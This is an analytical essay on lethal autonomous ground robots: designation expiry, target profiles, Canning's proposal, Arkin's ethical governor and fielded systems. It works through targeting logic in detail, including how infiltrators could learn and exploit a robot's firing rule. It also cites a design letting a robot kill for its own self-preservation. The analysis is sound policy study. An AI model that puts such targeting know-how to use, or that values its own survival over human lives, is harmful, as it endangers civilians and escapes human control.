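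Unless the operator's designation of a target ends with the first burst, a robot armed with a machine gun may keep shooting at a person who is too badly wounded to fight, because its software still tracks him after he falls. An exploding drone does not raise this problem because it attacks only once.

Software has the best chance of coping with a bystander, because it only has to detect that another person is close to the line of fire. SMASH's "no fire" warning is a step towards such a check. The check must also cover people behind the target, whom a bullet may reach, and, for a grenade launcher, everyone within range of the fragments.

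### How long a mark should last

All these errors become more likely as time passes, so it makes sense to give each designation a time limit, which should run from the last image the operator saw rather than from the press of the button. An operator who is still watching and can cancel in effect keeps renewing the decision, but this stops when the link is lost.

How long a designation should last depends on the target. A warehouse stays where it is, although the soldiers in it may leave. A tank can drive off, but it remains a military object even if its crew abandon it. A man with a rifle can drop it and raise his hands in a second or two.

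The acceptable time between designation and firing also depends on how quickly someone else could reach the target. If the nearest cover is 60 m away, a person leaving it would take 40 seconds to reach the target walking at 1.5 metres per second, or 12 seconds running at 5 metres per second. In a wood, where someone could be behind a tree 6 m from the target, those times fall to four seconds and just over one second. A commander might accept a longer period if they know that the civilians have left, but should not if they are only guessing.

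A drone's mark on a target lasts only until the drone hits something or crashes. The locking range of NORDA's modules grew from 400 m to 2,000 m by the summer of 2025, so at 100 km/h the longest gap between the human decision and the explosion grew from about 14 seconds to 72. But a gun on a parked robot could keep a mark open for as long as its battery lasts, unless a designer or a commander sets an expiry.

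If the limit for a person on foot in a wood is a few seconds, designation loses much of its advantage there. The machine may still time the shot better than the operator would, but it can't wait long for the target to reappear. Designation suits vehicles and gun positions much better, since they change more slowly. Yet the targets in most published accounts of armed ground robots in Ukraine are infantry on foot.

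### Rules on expiry and cancellation

US policy has a general rule of this kind but doesn't specify a number of seconds. The Department of Defense requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish each engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The rule covers semi-autonomous weapons, including guns that time their own fire. Before an autonomous weapon is developed, senior officials must also verify that its design meets the requirement, but a purely semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need that review.

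The rule's weakness is that an operator's intentions are hard to enforce unless somebody records them. A tap on a screen doesn't show whether the operator meant "shoot him if he steps out now" or "shoot him whenever you can". A designer could solve this by making the operator choose a time limit along with the target. The US patent for robotic combat vehicles partly does this by putting a time limit on approvals.

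For homing munitions that lock on after launch, the Department of Defense instead requires crews to use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This works for a missile that arrives over a tank column in open country, but is much harder to arrange for a robot beside a path that anyone may use.

This wording may change, because the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security.

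NORDA's trial tested cancellation. The drone dived at the SUV by itself twice, and both times the pilot took back control just before impact. But he did so over a working radio link. The module is meant for situations where jamming cuts that link, and the pilot then can't cancel the attack.

### The forest track with the link lost

Suppose the operator again waits until the three figures are 150 m away and the long object looks like a rifle. The neighbouring unit has said it has no patrol out. The operator marks the leading figure, but a tree blocks the line of fire, so the robot waits. Ten seconds later, with the figures at 135 m, the link fails.

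The operator's last image showed three people walking towards the robot, one apparently with a rifle and none with raised hands. It did not show whether the other two were fighters.

If the leading figure steps clear two seconds later with the rifle still in his hands, the robot fires. Very little has changed since that last image, and the operator would probably have approved the shot. A robot that needed endorsement would not have fired. The other two figures drop to the ground, and the robot may not fire at them.

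Suppose the line of fire stays blocked for 20 seconds. The three bunch together behind a fallen trunk, and their warm outlines merge on the thermal camera. The man in front notices the robot, lays down the rifle and raises his hands. When the outlines separate at 105 m, the software puts its box around one of them and the robot has a clear shot. It then shoots either the man the operator chose, who is now surrendering, or someone else.

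Both mistakes would have been prevented if the mark had expired five seconds after the last image, when the three figures were about 127 m from the robot and no one had reached the trunk. But if the three were infiltrators who did not intend to surrender, they would have reached the robot 85 seconds later without it firing.

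## The machine fires at anything in a specified target set

A designation covers one target and should expire soon after the link fails. A commander who wants a robot to guard a road all night without a link needs to give it a broader authorisation, such as a specified target set.

### How to specify a set

A specified target set combines a target profile with limits on where the robot may fire, for how long and how many times. An order might authorise up to two engagements of tracked vehicles within 300 m of a ford, between 10 pm and 4 am.

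*Target profiles* (2019), by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, contrasts applying force to a "where and when" with applying force to a "what". A gunner who shells a bridge chooses the place and the moment, whereas a commander who authorises a robot to fire at tanks chooses the kind of object, and the place and moment depend on what the sensors detect. The limits set on the robot are therefore the commander's only control over where and when it fires.

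Some weapons search a very small area. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes an artillery shell that American forces fired in Iraq in 2003. Each shell released two submunitions on parachutes, and these scanned a circle about 150 m across for vehicles. The United States also developed and tested a small flying weapon that could search a much larger area, but never fielded it. Robert Work, whom Deveraux quotes, says defence leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially as search areas grew or missions lengthened.

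A longer authorisation gives the robot more chances to fire at the wrong vehicle. Suppose a logging machine that matches the profile "tracked vehicle" uses the road once every four days on average. The robot has about a 6 percent chance of encountering it during a six-hour authorisation, but would encounter it seven or eight times in a month.

A limit on the number of shots restricts the total damage and gives someone a chance to look at what the weapon hit before authorising more, but it does not make the weapon better at choosing targets. Suppose a weapon recognises trucks by the heat of their engines, and its area contains four military trucks and twelve civilian ones. If it is equally likely to find any of them, its first shot has a one-in-four chance of hitting a military truck. Allowing more shots would produce more hits and more mistakes in roughly the same proportion.

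### Why a profile is only a proxy

People who lay anti-vehicle mines usually want to destroy military vehicles, but a simple mine detects only weight. Article 36 gives 150 kg as an example of the pressure that sets one off, compared with 10 kg for an anti-personnel mine. The higher threshold protects most people on foot, but a tractor or a school bus can still set off the mine. Raising the threshold further would spare some civilian cars but also some light military vehicles.

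Israel's Harpy drone uses a much better proxy, the signals that radars emit. It has been able to find and attack radars this way since the early 1990s, and few civilians operate air-defence radars. But if the crew switch off their radar, it no longer matches the profile, even though it is still a military target. And if they put it on a hospital roof, the signal carries no information about the patients underneath. Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, has said that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets, although its promotional material described the drone as operating autonomously.

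A camera gives a ground robot far more detail than a weight or radio sensor does, but that can make the profile harder to understand. If software learns to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures, nobody may know exactly which features it relies on. It might then match an object that looks nothing like a tank to a person. Article 36 argues that commanders need to know everything that is likely to match a profile, including things they don't want to attack. A developer who tests an engine-heat detector only on armoured vehicles can't assure a commander that the weapon will attack nothing else. The group also wants to prohibit weapons that can change their own profiles after activation, because they would attack a different set of targets from the one the commander approved.

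One possible improvement is to add exceptions, such as holding fire near a vehicle with a red cross. Article 36 objects that the law presumes things to be civilian unless evidence shows otherwise, while a list of exceptions protects only what the sensors can recognise. Such a list would not protect a farmer's unmarked van. Each exception also brings the target set closer to pre-programmed rules of engagement.

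### Canning's proposal: machines against machines

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006), John Canning, a US Navy engineer, suggested a simple rule for choosing target sets: "Let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". He thought armed robots would be too expensive to use in large numbers if each one needed an operator. Under his rule, robots would find and destroy enemy weapons without human approval. If commanders wanted to attack people, an operator would take control.

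Canning compared this to aiming at the bow or the arrow but not the archer. People might still die, but only as a secondary consequence. The robot would warn the enemy that it was about to destroy his weapon, so he could abandon it and live, and it might first use a non-lethal device to drive him away. This restriction was voluntary. A military lawyer Canning quotes saw no legal difference between targeting a gun and targeting the fighter holding it. Canning cited automatic missile defences and anti-tank mines as precedents. Anti-tank mines had caused much less international controversy than anti-personnel mines.

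The difficulty is that people carry weapons. If a machine gun's rounds spread by one thousandth of a radian, they cover a width of 40 cm at 400 m, several times the thickness of a rifle, so a robot that shoots at a rifle from that distance is in practice shooting at the person holding it. Vehicles are larger but usually have people inside. A tank's crew may not hear a warning over the engine, and a shot that destroys the tank may well kill them.

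Warnings also take time, and Canning wanted his robots to act faster than the enemy could respond. That is hard to combine with giving the enemy time to walk away. His slides on protecting the robot seem to abandon the rule. In them, firing at the robot counts as establishing hostile intent, and the robot is then to "kill the source", which may be a man with a rifle.

The proposal works best against uncrewed weapons. Russia now fields thousands of ground robots, so "enemy ground robots" would be a useful target set today. But some ground robots evacuate the wounded, and a machine that attacks every enemy robot it detects could kill a wounded soldier, whom the law protects.

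### Sets of objects and sets of people

Campaigners want to write a similar distinction into law. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people. It would limit the rest, for instance by allowing them to target only objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch (2026) joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, but they don't specify in their joint statement which weapons belong in each group.

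Under such rules, a robot's target set could still be "tanks", with suitable limits, but not "armed men". Canning would have made much the same distinction, but with the opposite aim of letting armies use many more armed robots.

Article 36 defends the ban on moral grounds, arguing that a machine that targets people reduces them to data points before it kills them, which is objectionable even when they are enemy soldiers. The group distinguishes this from objecting to any weapon that harms people, so its argument does not rule out attacking a crewed tank. This distinction is hard to accept from the crew's point of view, because they too die when sensor data matches a profile, even if the profile describes their vehicle.

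The practical reason is more convincing. An enemy tank is a military object whoever is inside it, and civilians rarely own anything that looks like one. Whether a person may be attacked depends on their allegiance and conduct, which can change while their appearance stays almost the same. Surrender is also less of a problem with objects, but a crew may still climb out with their hands up while the robot is allowed to fire at the tank beside them. Deveraux notes that Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who doubts that robots can discriminate between targets, accepts that a weapon unable to recognise surrender could be ethical in roles where surrender is rare.

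US policy already treats some attacks on objects more leniently than attacks on people. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before it enters service. The Department of Defense waives this requirement for operator-supervised weapons that attack only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, to defend a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle. A ground robot that automatically shoots at drones attacking it could qualify. If the same robot could also select and shoot soldiers by itself, it would need senior approval. The policy does not cover mines, so a pressure mine does not need this approval even though it is much less selective than the robot.

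### When a group becomes a class

The Department of Defense distinguishes a particular group of tanks from a type of tank, but it doesn't explain what happens when a group breaks up. Just Security gives the example of tanks that scatter before a drone swarm arrives.

Suppose reconnaissance finds eight tanks at a crossroads. A commander selects them, and the drones arrive 20 minutes later. At 30 km/h, a tank could be 10 km away in any direction by then, so the eight could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the drones had arrived after one minute, the circle would have covered less than one square kilometre.

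If another drone has followed each tank the whole time, the eight are still the tanks the commander selected, however far apart they are. If nobody has followed them, the swarm can only search for objects that look like tanks. It may find some of the eight, tanks from another enemy company, or tanks from the commander's own side, since Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s. Because it is then searching for a type of target, the swarm is an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Confining the search to one area makes it safer but doesn't identify the tanks the commander selected.

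What the drones should do next depends on what the commander intended. If the commander meant "destroy those eight tanks" and the swarm can no longer tell which they are, it should break off or ask for a new decision, as US policy requires when a weapon can't complete an engagement as intended. If the commander meant "destroy any armour near the crossroads", the order already described a class of targets while the tanks were still in formation.

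Deveraux draws a similar line for artillery. A weapon sent to strike a battery at a suspected location is attacking a group, whereas one sent into enemy territory to search for artillery is not. But a battery can move too, and a weapon that finds the location empty and keeps looking then falls into the second category.

Confusing a group with a class may do little harm when the targets are tanks, because any enemy tank is normally a lawful target, whether or not it was at the crossroads. The confusion is far more dangerous when the targets are people on foot. Five fighters who leave a farmhouse at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 1.8 km of it after 20 minutes, an area of about 10 square kilometres. A robot that has lost track of them can look only for people, or perhaps for people carrying long objects, and some of those it finds may be villagers.

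### Judgement before activation

Supporters of target sets say that a person still makes the decision, but earlier. Deveraux, a US Army strategist, argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and determine when and where to use them. He thinks the debate has focused too much on the last moments of a strike. Artillery crews often can't see who is there when their shells land, but a person still decided to fire.

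Deveraux wants the Pentagon to specify what this earlier judgement must involve. Certified staff would complete a checklist for each mission, covering where the weapon may attack, how long it may operate without human contact and which targets it may attack in each phase. They would also have to explain why the mission called for an autonomous weapon. A brigade or battalion commander could authorise the less controversial weapons, but a weapon that operated deep in enemy territory might need approval from a division or a joint task force. After an unintended attack, investigators would examine the whole mission, including the choice of weapon.

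Planning in advance allows more time for judgement. A staff with an afternoon to prepare can check patrol schedules, ask whether anyone still lives nearby and consult a lawyer, whereas an operator looking at a pale shape on a screen may have only seconds. People who decide at the last moment also misidentify targets. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Sharkey rejects weapons that attack without a person, but his preference for slow, deliberate judgement gives some support to advance planning. However, he wants someone to deliberate about the particular target, while the planners deliberate about a class of targets.

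*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons on legal grounds, arguing that critics misunderstand the rule against making civilians the object of attack and define these weapons too broadly. If the rule binds combatants, a commander might comply by sending a weapon only where everything that matches its profile is a lawful target. Target sets can also make attacks more selective. Artillery fire on a wood endangers everyone in it, but a weapon that attacks only tanks will not aim at someone gathering firewood.

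The comparison with artillery becomes less convincing the longer the weapon stays active. Gunners usually fire on information about a place, and the shells land soon afterwards, but a commander who leaves a robot at a crossroads until morning has to predict who will come past.

Two of Deveraux's examples show how much can depend on that prediction. Both involve an "aerial minefield" of drones that circle over an area and attack whatever matches their target criteria. In one, they may attack only armoured or tracked vehicles. In the other, they watch an enemy supply route and may attack if they see three or more vehicles together. Three buses full of evacuees would meet those criteria, which do almost nothing to protect civilians, so an order like this would be defensible only if the commander had very good reason to believe that no civilians used the road.

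Deveraux considers banning attacks on people and wheeled vehicles that look civilian, but thinks that allowing only easily distinguishable targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, would make the weapons much less useful. He sees no technical reason why machines could not recognise fighters by their weapons, uniforms and location, but offers no test results to support this. He also expects the first such weapons to stay far from civilians and friendly troops, and to resemble circling munitions or submarines more than tanks. His argument is therefore much stronger for a drone deep behind enemy lines than for a robot in a wood where patrols and villagers use the same paths.

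Some of his argument may soon become policy. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". But NDTV reports that the Pentagon told Bloomberg its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

### The V2U and Kargu-2 claims

People often cite the V2U drone as evidence that armies already use target sets in this way. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025, and that Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that can circle while it looks for something to attack. It can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible.

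The other is the Turkish Kargu-2, which appeared in a 2021 report to the UN Security Council on the civil war in Libya. The Libyan government's forces used the drone, without a data connection to its operator, against supply convoys and retreating fighters, and some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

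Neither claim establishes that a drone chose its own target. The description of the V2U comes from a country at war with Russia. That country may have examined the drone closely, but it also has an interest in how people see it. A missing data link doesn't show which release criterion the drone used, because a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator marked looks the same from the ground as one that found the target by itself. To tell them apart, investigators would need the drone's records or reliable evidence of what the operator did before losing contact.

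### The forest track with two target sets

Suppose that at dusk the commander authorises attacks on "armoured vehicles" on the forest track between ten and four. The three figures on foot don't match that description, so the robot does not fire at them. That is the right result if they are villagers or a returning patrol, but if they are infiltrators, they can walk up to the robot and put an explosive charge under it.

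At two in the morning, an armoured personnel carrier comes round the bend. Its hull shape, tracks and hot engine match the profile, and the robot fires. The carrier may be what the commander wanted to hit, but it could also be one that the robot's own side captured last week, or it could be carrying wounded soldiers and marked with a painted red cross that the thermal camera cannot detect. The commander can avoid hitting a captured carrier by keeping friendly vehicles off the track. The target set must also suit the weapon. A heavy machine gun may pierce a light carrier, but firing it at a tank would only reveal the robot's position.

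Now suppose the set is "armed people". At 400 m the long object could still be a rifle, a spade or a folded stretcher, so whether the robot fires depends on the software's confidence threshold for a match. If the threshold is low, the robot may fire on a stretcher party. If it is high, the robot waits until the figures are 150 m away and the object looks like a rifle.

At that point the leading figure stops and raises both hands, with his rifle hanging from his shoulder. He is still an armed person, so the robot fires at him. If the three are a friendly patrol that got lost and came back the wrong way, the robot still fires at them, because they are all armed people too.

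A limit of one burst would at least let someone reconsider. After the leading figure falls, the other two bend over him and one picks up the rifle, perhaps to use it or to move it out of the way. Either way, he now matches the profile. The robot has used its one burst, so it cannot fire again until someone authorises another. If the link is down, it may be unable to fire for the rest of the night.

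## The machine applies pre-programmed rules of engagement

A robot with pre-programmed rules of engagement could hold its fire when an armed man raises his hands, whereas a robot with "armed people" as its target set would still fire. The best-known design for such a rule-following robot is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

### What rules of engagement contain

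Rules of engagement usually give soldiers two kinds of permission. Status-based rules let them attack people because of who they are. Once a government has declared an enemy army hostile, that army's troops may be attacked even while they sleep. Conduct-based rules depend on what someone does. The US standing rules, for example, allow self-defence against a hostile act, such as opening fire, and against hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force.

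ROE also contain restrictions, many of them political and stricter than the law of war. They may forbid firing across a border or let only a senior commander authorize heavy weapons. At a checkpoint, they often call for graduated force, in which soldiers shout, then show their weapons, then fire a warning shot, and shoot at the person only if all of that fails.

| Clause | What a robot could measure | What it would have to interpret |
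|---|---|---|
| Fire only in this area, between these hours | Position, range, time | Very little |
| Do not fire near a hospital | Distance to hospitals on a stored map | Whether a farmhouse has become an aid station |
| Enemy soldiers may be attacked | Uniform, equipment | Allegiance, surrender, wounds |
| Return fire | Flash, sound, impact of bullets | Who fired, and at whom |
| Respond to hostile intent | Direction of a weapon, speed of approach | What the person means to do |
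| Warn before firing | Whether the loudspeaker worked | Whether the person heard, understood and had time to obey |
| Use no more force than necessary | Rounds fired, type of weapon | How much force would be enough |

Rules about place and time are easy to program. A robot can also play a recorded warning, wait ten seconds and measure whether the person has come closer, but a person who keeps walking may be deaf or may not speak the language. American soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq killed drivers who had apparently not understood the signal to stop. A robot programmed to treat everyone who keeps approaching after a warning as hostile would make the same mistake whenever someone had not heard or understood the warning.

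ROE also change, sometimes overnight. If jamming cuts a robot's link before it receives the new rules for a ceasefire, the robot will keep applying the old ones after the ceasefire starts. A programmer can reduce this danger by making the permission to fire expire unless someone renews it, but then an enemy can stop the robot from firing by jamming the link until the permission expires.

### How Arkin's governor works

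Arkin described his design in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and in a 2009 book. He wrote in the report's conclusions that he wanted robots that would "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity". Schneier (2008) reproduced those conclusions in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

The design has four parts. Park, in *Ronald C. Arkin*, explains that the governor reviews each action before the robot carries it out, while a second component limits which actions the robot can choose. An "ethical adaptor" changes the robot's constraints after something goes wrong, and a "responsibility advisor" helps assign responsibility to a person.

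The governor sits between the robot's ordinary control software and its weapon. When the control software proposes a shot, the governor collects statements about the situation from sensors, maps and orders, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital". It then tests these statements against prohibitions, which describe situations in which the robot must not fire, and obligations, which describe situations in which its orders require it to fire. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in memory between missions, and changing them requires two-key permission. Staff load the mission's rules of engagement separately.

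In simplified form, the robot fires if and only if all of this holds:

**A** and **λ ≥ τ** and **no f in F is true** and **at least one o in O is true** and **D ≤ L**

- A means that people have authorised lethal force, that military necessity exists and that someone has accepted responsibility.
- λ is the software's certainty, between 0 and 1, that the target belongs to a class it may attack, and τ is the threshold that someone set before the mission.
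- F is the set of active prohibitions and O the set of active obligations.
- D is the lowest collateral damage that the software expects from any available weapon and aiming point that break no prohibition. L is the most damage that the target's military importance is supposed to justify.

By default, the robot does not fire. Unless someone has loaded an obligation, the test's last condition on orders cannot be met. The robot also holds fire when certainty is low, although it may move to get a better view. Arkin's use of obligations is stricter than ordinary ROE, which mostly permit soldiers to shoot without requiring it, but it also removes discretion. A soldier who may shoot a frightened teenager carrying a rifle can decide not to, whereas the robot fires once every condition holds.

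A prohibition stops a shot only if the software recognizes that it applies. If a branch hides a surrendering man's hands, the software does not conclude that he is surrendering, and a ban on shooting people who surrender has no effect. A designer could instead require positive evidence that the target is not protected, such as evidence that he is not surrendering and not wounded. But if the software could establish each of five such facts from the camera nine times out of ten, independently of the others, it would establish all five only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The robot would then often hold fire against real attackers.

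The collateral-damage step starts with the most effective weapon and searches for an aiming point that would hurt the fewest civilians and damage the fewest buildings. If the expected damage is still too high, the software tries a weaker weapon. In the prototype, the limit depended on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justified no collateral damage, one rated 2 a low level, and one rated 5 a high level. Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration.

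Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the US Army Research Office, reports that his team tested the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding an aiming point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

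The convoy had a rating of 2. With a rating of 1, the governor would have had to spare the taxi or block the attack. The person who entered the rating beforehand had therefore made the hardest moral judgement in the scenario, and the logic did not check whether that rating was a good one.

Arkin also gave the operator two overrides, which he described to Communications of the ACM. One is "like a big red button" that stops the robot from shooting. The other lets the operator insist on a shot that the governor has blocked. With the second override, a person endorses the shot, and the governor can no longer guarantee that the robot stays within its programmed rules.

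### The forest track under the governor

Suppose the commander's staff load one obligation, to engage any armed person on the track who fires or points a weapon at the robot. The prohibitions bar the robot from firing at anyone who has raised their hands or is carrying a wounded person, and from firing at all when a friendly patrol is due. The certainty threshold is 0.9.

When the three figures are 400 m away, the software's certainty that the leading one is armed is only 0.4, so the robot holds fire. At 150 m the certainty has risen to 0.93. No patrol is due and nobody has raised their hands, but the man's rifle points at the ground, so no rule obliges the robot to fire. It still holds fire, whereas a robot with "armed people" as its target set would have shot him by now.

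The leading figure then raises both hands. The governor reclassifies him as a noncombatant and sends friendly forces a request to take him prisoner. If the link is down, nobody receives the request, and the robot can't take him prisoner itself.

Suppose the three are a friendly patrol that got lost. The schedule shows no patrol, so the prohibition does not protect them. They notice a machine with a gun beside the track, and the leading soldier aims at it, as most soldiers would. This triggers the robot's obligation to fire, so it shoots him.

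If the three are infiltrators and the leading one opens fire, the governor lets the robot fire back. With a machine gun, the robot may be able to hit him alone. A grenade's fragments could also reach the other two, so the governor's decision on using the grenade launcher depends on the necessity rating and on whether the software counts two unidentified people as civilians. Suppose the robot uses the machine gun and the shooter falls. One of his companions picks up the rifle, and the muzzle briefly swings towards the robot. On a thermal image, that may look the same as taking aim.

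An enemy who has watched the robot for a few nights might also learn its rule. Infiltrators could then keep their rifles slung and walk up to the robot with an explosive charge. To prevent this, the staff could add "anyone who comes within 30 m" to the rule, but the robot could then fire on villagers, who also use the track.

### The case for a robot that can wait

ROE let soldiers act on suspected hostile intent because a soldier who waits for proof may be killed first. Arkin argues that a robot does not have to protect itself and so need not shoot first. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, similarly hold that robots need not appeal to self-defence and should value civilian lives above their own survival. This is Arkin's best argument, partly because it also makes the programming easier. An army that can accept losing the robot can delete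 the clause on hostile intent and let the robot respond only to an actual attack, which is much easier to detect.

Arkin's other main argument is that robots have no fear or anger. He relied on a 2006 survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10 percent of them reported mistreating noncombatants, for instance by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent overall thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment.

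These figures are disturbing, and the truth could be worse, since they rest on troops' own reports. But they are little help in judging shooting, because they include abuses such as kicking a prisoner or smashing a door, which a governor on a machine gun would not prevent. The survey also covers only humans, and nobody has measured how often a robot with a governor would shoot the wrong person on a real battlefield.

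Arkin's best argument is that robots can wait, but a teleoperated robot can wait just as well, since its operator is also out of danger. The argument therefore supports using robots instead of riflemen. It supports pre-programmed ROE over per-shot endorsement only where the link fails or there are too few operators. Operators' anger is a somewhat better reason to prefer the software, because an operator who has just watched friends die on a screen may still want revenge.

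Armies also seem unlikely to build such patient robots, and Arkin and his two colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee they would. A robot that holds a position often protects the soldiers behind it, so letting the enemy destroy it would endanger them too. Arkin's own research started from a less restrained machine. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, Arkin and Moshkina describe an autonomous robot that may use lethal force both for its mission and "for the robot's own self-preservation".

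Arkin and Moshkina also ran an online opinion survey of the military, policymakers, robotics researchers and the public. Arkin reports that 56 percent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. People with military experience and policymakers were more accepting than the public. The sample does not represent any of these groups well, because Arkin and Moshkina recruited mostly through mailing lists, newsgroups and advertising, and the typical respondent was a young man who liked robots. Such a sample would probably lean towards accepting the technology, which makes the majority against it more striking. For the questions about roles and situations, respondents had to assume that the robots followed the same laws as soldiers, so better compliance with those laws might not have changed the objectors' minds.

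### What the governor takes for granted

The governor's logic is useful only if its information about the target is correct. If the camera system misclassifies a stretcher as a rifle, the governor will apply its rules as though a rifle were present. Arkin openly assumed that robots would eventually be able to tell fighters from civilians, and in his simulations the drone had already identified the enemy correctly. Test data are needed to show whether real sensors can do this on the ground.

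Better cameras would not resolve disagreements about what the rules mean. At the end of Park's synopsis, New York University law scholar Sarah Knuckey calls Arkin's writing on programming the laws of war overly optimistic, because lawyers have argued for a decade over core concepts such as direct participation in hostilities, the conduct for which civilians lose their protection. Philip Alston, also a law scholar at the university, finds the idea of reducing those laws to "programmable formulae" far more problematic than Arkin suggests. He adds that years of Defense Department funding for the research helped soothe the consciences of people who want to minimise their own casualties and maximise the enemy's.

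Hostile intent shows the difficulty best. Suppose a perfect sensor reports that a man 80 m away is holding a phone and looking at the robot. He may be about to detonate a bomb, or he may be filming the robot. A soldier could guess from what happened in the village that morning, the man's face, or how suddenly the street emptied. A programmer can turn some of these clues into conditions, but has to think of them months earlier, without knowing the village.

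Arkin acknowledged this in his 2007 report, whose list of "daunting problems" includes turning international protocols and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use. It is fair to require only that software interpret intent better than soldiers, who arguably often do it badly. But simulations with correct labels can't show that anyone has met that standard.

The governor is much more convincing as an extra safeguard. An army could still require a person to endorse each shot, and let the software block an endorsed shot near a mapped hospital or outside the permitted area. If the software missed a prohibition, the shot would still have needed a person's approval, and a false alarm would only delay the shot. Arkin designed the governor as an add-on to existing control software, so this use would not require a different kind of machine.

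### Machines that already fire by rule

Active protection systems on armoured vehicles are the clearest working example. Israel's Trophy, which has protected tanks in combat since 2011, uses radar to track incoming rockets and missiles. If its computer calculates that one will hit the tank, the system automatically fires a cluster of projectiles at the incoming weapon. A grenade that travels at 250 metres per second covers 100 metres in 0.4 seconds. No crew member could approve a shot in that time, so the crew only decides whether to switch the system on.

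Trophy in effect applies a conduct-based rule, but the rule needs no interpretation because a grenade's speed and course are enough to show that it threatens the tank. The system can still hurt soldiers standing too close. It also works out where the grenade came from, but the crew decides whether to shoot at the person who fired it.

Counter-rocket guns apply similar rules at longer range. The US Army put the Navy's radar-guided Phalanx gun on trailers to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Phalanx can fire automatically or wait for an operator. Public descriptions of its use in Iraq differ on whether operators had to approve firing or only had a few seconds to stop it, so its use there is weak evidence that the Army let the gun fire on its own.

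South Korea's SGR-A1 is closer to an armed ground robot because its targets are people. It is a fixed sentry gun for the Demilitarized Zone, with cameras, tracking software and voice recognition. Lawfare cites a 2007 interview with Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built the gun, as one of the first reports that it can fire by itself. Yoo said that a human, not the robot, should make the final decision to shoot. Lawfare infers that the robot must be able to make that decision, but the remark does not establish this. Arkin, many news outlets and a university report for the US Office of Naval Research also describe an autonomous function, but the maker, Samsung Techwin, denies that the gun has one.

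The extract of the same essay published as Stanford CIS's *The Foreign Policy Essay* concludes that nobody can be sure. It adds that neither the company nor South Korea could have admitted to such a function, given the bad press about killer robots on the border, so the denial is weak evidence too. Alex Pazos, a Samsung Techwin director, told the Tribune-Review for *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* that the robot cannot use lethal force until a person activates a trigger or inserts a key. Requiring a trigger for each shot would be endorsement, but a key that a soldier turns at the start of a night shift could let the gun fire without further approval until morning.

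The rules in the Demilitarized Zone are unusually simple because nobody is supposed to be there. But some people who cross it are North Korean soldiers trying to defect. If the rules allowed the gun to shoot anyone who failed to give the password, it would kill these defectors.

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret with a 12.7 mm machine gun, which its maker, DoDAAM, has sold to customers in the Middle East. DoDAAM has said that the original version could fire automatically, but that customers asked for safeguards. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give permission for each shot, which is a form of human endorsement.

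On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing sector, killing nine soldiers and wounding fourteen. The gun can take its aim from a radar and computer, but accounts of the exercise indicate that the crew had it in manual mode. The defence force's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small pin that had sheared. Early reports had suggested a software fault, and people often cite the accident as a case of an automatic weapon firing on its own side.

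The accident is therefore very little evidence about programmed rules, since no computer appears to have selected the soldiers as targets. Like the loose wire on SWORDS, it concerns the machinery that every release criterion depends on. A governor would not have stopped that gun, because it checks only the shots its own software proposes.

### Recent attempts to encode the rules

Arkin's programmers had to write each rule by hand in formal logic. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may reduce this work because they can turn written instructions into code. The most useful test of this is civilian. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a system that checks an AI agent's actions against rules while the agent runs, much as the governor does. In one experiment, a language model wrote rules to keep a self-driving car within six traffic laws, and the rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight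 scenarios. In other tests, the model's rules missed some unsafe actions and blocked some safe ones, mostly because they were too rigid where the original requirement was vague.

Traffic law should be easier for a machine to apply than rules of engagement. It mostly concerns measurable things such as distances, speeds and signals, and other drivers usually aren't trying to deceive the car. If a model has trouble with vague requirements in traffic law, it will probably have more trouble with "hostile intent".

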